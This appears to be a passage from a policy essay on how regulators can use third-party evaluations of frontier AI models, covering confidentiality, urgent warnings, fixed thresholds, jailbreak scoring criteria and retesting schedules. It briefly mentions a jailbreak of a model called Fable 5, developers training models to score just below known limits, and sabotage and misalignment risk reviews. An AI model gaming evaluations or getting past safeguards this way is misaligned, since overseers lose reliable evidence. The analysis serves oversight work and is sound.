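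The developer should still have a chance to correct factual errors. Brundage and colleagues want a structured process for this that prevents undue influence on the conclusions. For example, the developer could have five working days to send written corrections. The regulator would receive them along with the original report, so the developer could not quietly turn "failed" into "needs improvement". The regulator should not have to wait out the five days when findings are urgent.

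In its exercise with four companies, METR first wrote a private report for each company. A regulator could ask for these reports as well as the public one. The companies might then share less with METR, which could do little about it as long as access is voluntary. Europe's notified bodies don't face this problem because the law requires them to report refusals.

### Confidentiality and urgent warnings

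Evaluators have good reasons to accept confidentiality agreements, since a leak could help a competitor or a thief. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

A confidentiality agreement can protect a company's secrets and still let the evaluator report to the authorities. It could name a public office that may receive any finding, provided the office also keeps it confidential. Under OpenAI's published terms, by contrast, the evaluator needs the company's approval to disclose findings unless the law compels disclosure.

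An evaluator may also discover an urgent danger, such as a model on sale that reliably explains how to make a dangerous virus. An evaluator who reports it despite a contract that forbids doing so risks a lawsuit and the loss of future work. Illinois protects certain employees who raise concerns, but probably not outside evaluators. A law could close this gap by naming an office that takes urgent warnings, cancelling any contract term that forbids them, and protecting evaluators who report in good faith. It should normally require the evaluator to alert the developer at the same time, because the developer can often act fastest.

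Such a law would not require the developer to invite the evaluator back, so evaluators who depend on voluntary access would still have a reason to stay quiet about doubtful cases.

Publication requires more caution. For example, a public report on SecureBio's DNA-screening result can describe the task, the number of attempts and the success rate without naming the algorithm or the method. The DNA companies and the authorities need the full details to fix the weakness, and the evaluator can publish more once they have fixed it.

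Secrecy can also go too far. In June 2026, the US administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). Security may justify removing the details of an attack from a report, but it is hardly a reason to withhold the model version, the kind of test or the margin of error.

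### Fixed thresholds or case-by-case judgement?

OpenAI had set a threshold for hacking ability in its safety framework before it tested Sol. The company said Sol did not reach the highest level, "Cyber Critical". According to Fortune (2026), Sol found the beginnings of an attack on the Firefox and Chrome browsers but did not produce a working one. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the government still asked OpenAI to limit the launch, apparently its first such request before a release. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that about 20 companies, all with government approval, received the preview.

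If officials had set a threshold in advance, OpenAI would have known what to expect. A preset threshold would also make it harder for officials to favour one company or punish another. Herrera and Nolan describe a long-running feud between Anthropic and the administration, including a dispute over military use of the company's models, so outsiders can reasonably wonder whether Amazon's finding would have had the same consequences for another developer.

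But a fixed threshold is only as reliable as the measurement it depends on, as METR's unstable estimates for Sol showed. Developers can also train a model to score just below a known limit, and existing thresholds may not cover a new danger.

Officials can respond better to surprises when they use judgement, but companies find their decisions hard to predict. An administration official told Axios in June that models at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the government, but did not explain how officials would measure that level. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House also chose not to release its August testing framework. If a threshold is secret, companies lose most of the predictability that is the main reason for having one.

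Anthropic has proposed a middle way for jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. They would score each one on four criteria:

- how much it adds to what an attacker could already do with existing tools;
- how many different harmful tasks it unlocks;
- how little effort an attacker needs to use it;
- how easily someone could discover or obtain it.

On Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score close to zero on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same work. It might score high on effort because it took so little, since it was essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Adding up the scores could make the technique look more serious than it was, because an easy method is harmless if it gives the attacker nothing new. A regulator would have to decide how to combine the criteria and shouldn't leave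 that decision to the companies whose models it is judging.

The most practical approach is for a published threshold to trigger a review, with officials deciding on the response once they have seen the evidence. The authority could also commit to a deadline for the confirming test and to conditions for lifting a temporary restriction. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, and nobody had announced in advance what would end them. A documented procedure would also help the authority in court. Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI told Fortune that the Fable order was on "very shaky legal ground".

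### Who can question the report?

A regulator needs an engineer who has run similar tests and can read the transcripts, rerun a sample and spot a broken test environment. It needs a statistician to check whether there were enough attempts to support the conclusion, and a sector expert to judge how serious the harm would be. Someone with security training has to handle the dangerous details, and a lawyer has to connect the finding to a legal power. A small authority can borrow some of these people, but it should employ enough of them to know when it needs help.

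Companies are willing to send their own experts. OpenAI's specialists stayed in Washington during CAISI's tests of Sol to answer questions, according to Axios, and Anthropic sent senior technical staff during the dispute over Fable 5. Anthropic has since promised to provide staff and significant computing power for government testing. This saves time, since the developer knows its model best. But if officials can't check the company's answers, they are relying on the party with the most to lose from a bad result.

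For any alarming report, it is useful to ask whether an older or weaker model can do the same thing. In the Fable case, a small government team with access to a few public models could probably have checked this within hours. Finding such a model would not have proved Fable 5 safe, but it would have shown that removing Fable 5 alone did little to reduce the risk.

When a report is reassuring, officials should ask what results the evaluator would have expected if the model were dangerous. If the evaluator can't describe a result that would have changed its conclusion, the test is probably weak evidence that the model is safe.

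### Using another authority's results

Few countries can test every frontier model themselves, and some may not be given access. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the UK's AI Security Institute would not receive access to the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. British officials might then have to rely on American tests, whose results the US government no longer publishes.

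An authority that uses a test result from another country needs the full report and logs. It should check that the evaluator tested the version on sale in its own country, with the same filters and in the relevant languages. It also has to apply its own law. The European Commission, for example, could treat American test logs as evidence, but it would still have to show that the developer had broken the AI Act before fining it.

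In June, customers in other countries lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of an American order, and their own governments had probably never seen the evidence for that order.

Confidentiality agreements are an obstacle here too, because a developer that lets one government test its model may not have agreed to let it share the results with another. Agreements could name in advance the partner authorities that may receive results. For now, methods are probably easier to share than findings. METR works with the UK institute and gives technical assistance to the European AI Office, so both can learn from its experience even when it can't reveal what it found inside a company.

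Results do not transfer easily within the EU either. Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026), in *The Bathtub of European AI Governance*, argue that the AI Act involves many bodies in learning from evidence but lacks a clearly defined technical basis for sharing it. They propose technical sandboxes, testing environments in which companies, notified bodies and authorities would run consistent, repeatable tests. If a German and a Dutch notified body both tested face-recognition systems in this way, the Commission could compare the results directly. The proposal rests on a theoretical model of how the Act works, so it's uncertain how well the sandboxes would work for products as different as lifts and chatbots.

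### When should a model be tested again?

There are too few specialists to do a full evaluation after every update, but a regulator can require new tests of whatever the update could affect.

| Event | What to test again |
|---|---|
| The developer trains the model further | Dangerous abilities, behaviour and refusals |
| The developer changes a filter | The safeguards, including attacks that worked before |
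| The model gets new tools or internet access | Tasks that the model carries out as an agent |
| Someone finds a better elicitation method | Abilities that earlier tests may have missed |
| A serious incident occurs | The safeguard or monitoring that failed |

Fable 5's new classifier is an example of a changed filter. The underlying model stayed the same, so there was no obvious need to measure all its hacking abilities again. But the evaluators had to check whether the classifier stopped Amazon's technique and whether it opened a new gap.

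Ten updates to a model may each be too minor to require a new test, yet together make it very different from the version the evaluator tested. The developer should therefore compare each new version with the last tested version, and test results should expire after a fixed period even if the developer reports no important changes.

METR has already attached a condition of this kind to its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report. It reviewed two versions of the report, from February 11 and March 3, 2026, and listed the differences between its two reviews in an appendix. It also promised to publish an updated review if Anthropic's public version contained changes that materially affected METR's opinion.

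A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, so a test at public release can come too late. METR (2026) considers periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising for misalignment risks than an assessment of one model at its public release. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors periodically examine things that change slowly, such as how a company makes safety decisions, and carry out an extra review after a major release or serious incident, while software continuously monitors the model's behaviour for changes. A regulator could start with the automatic checks, since it can run them on a public model through an ordinary customer account.
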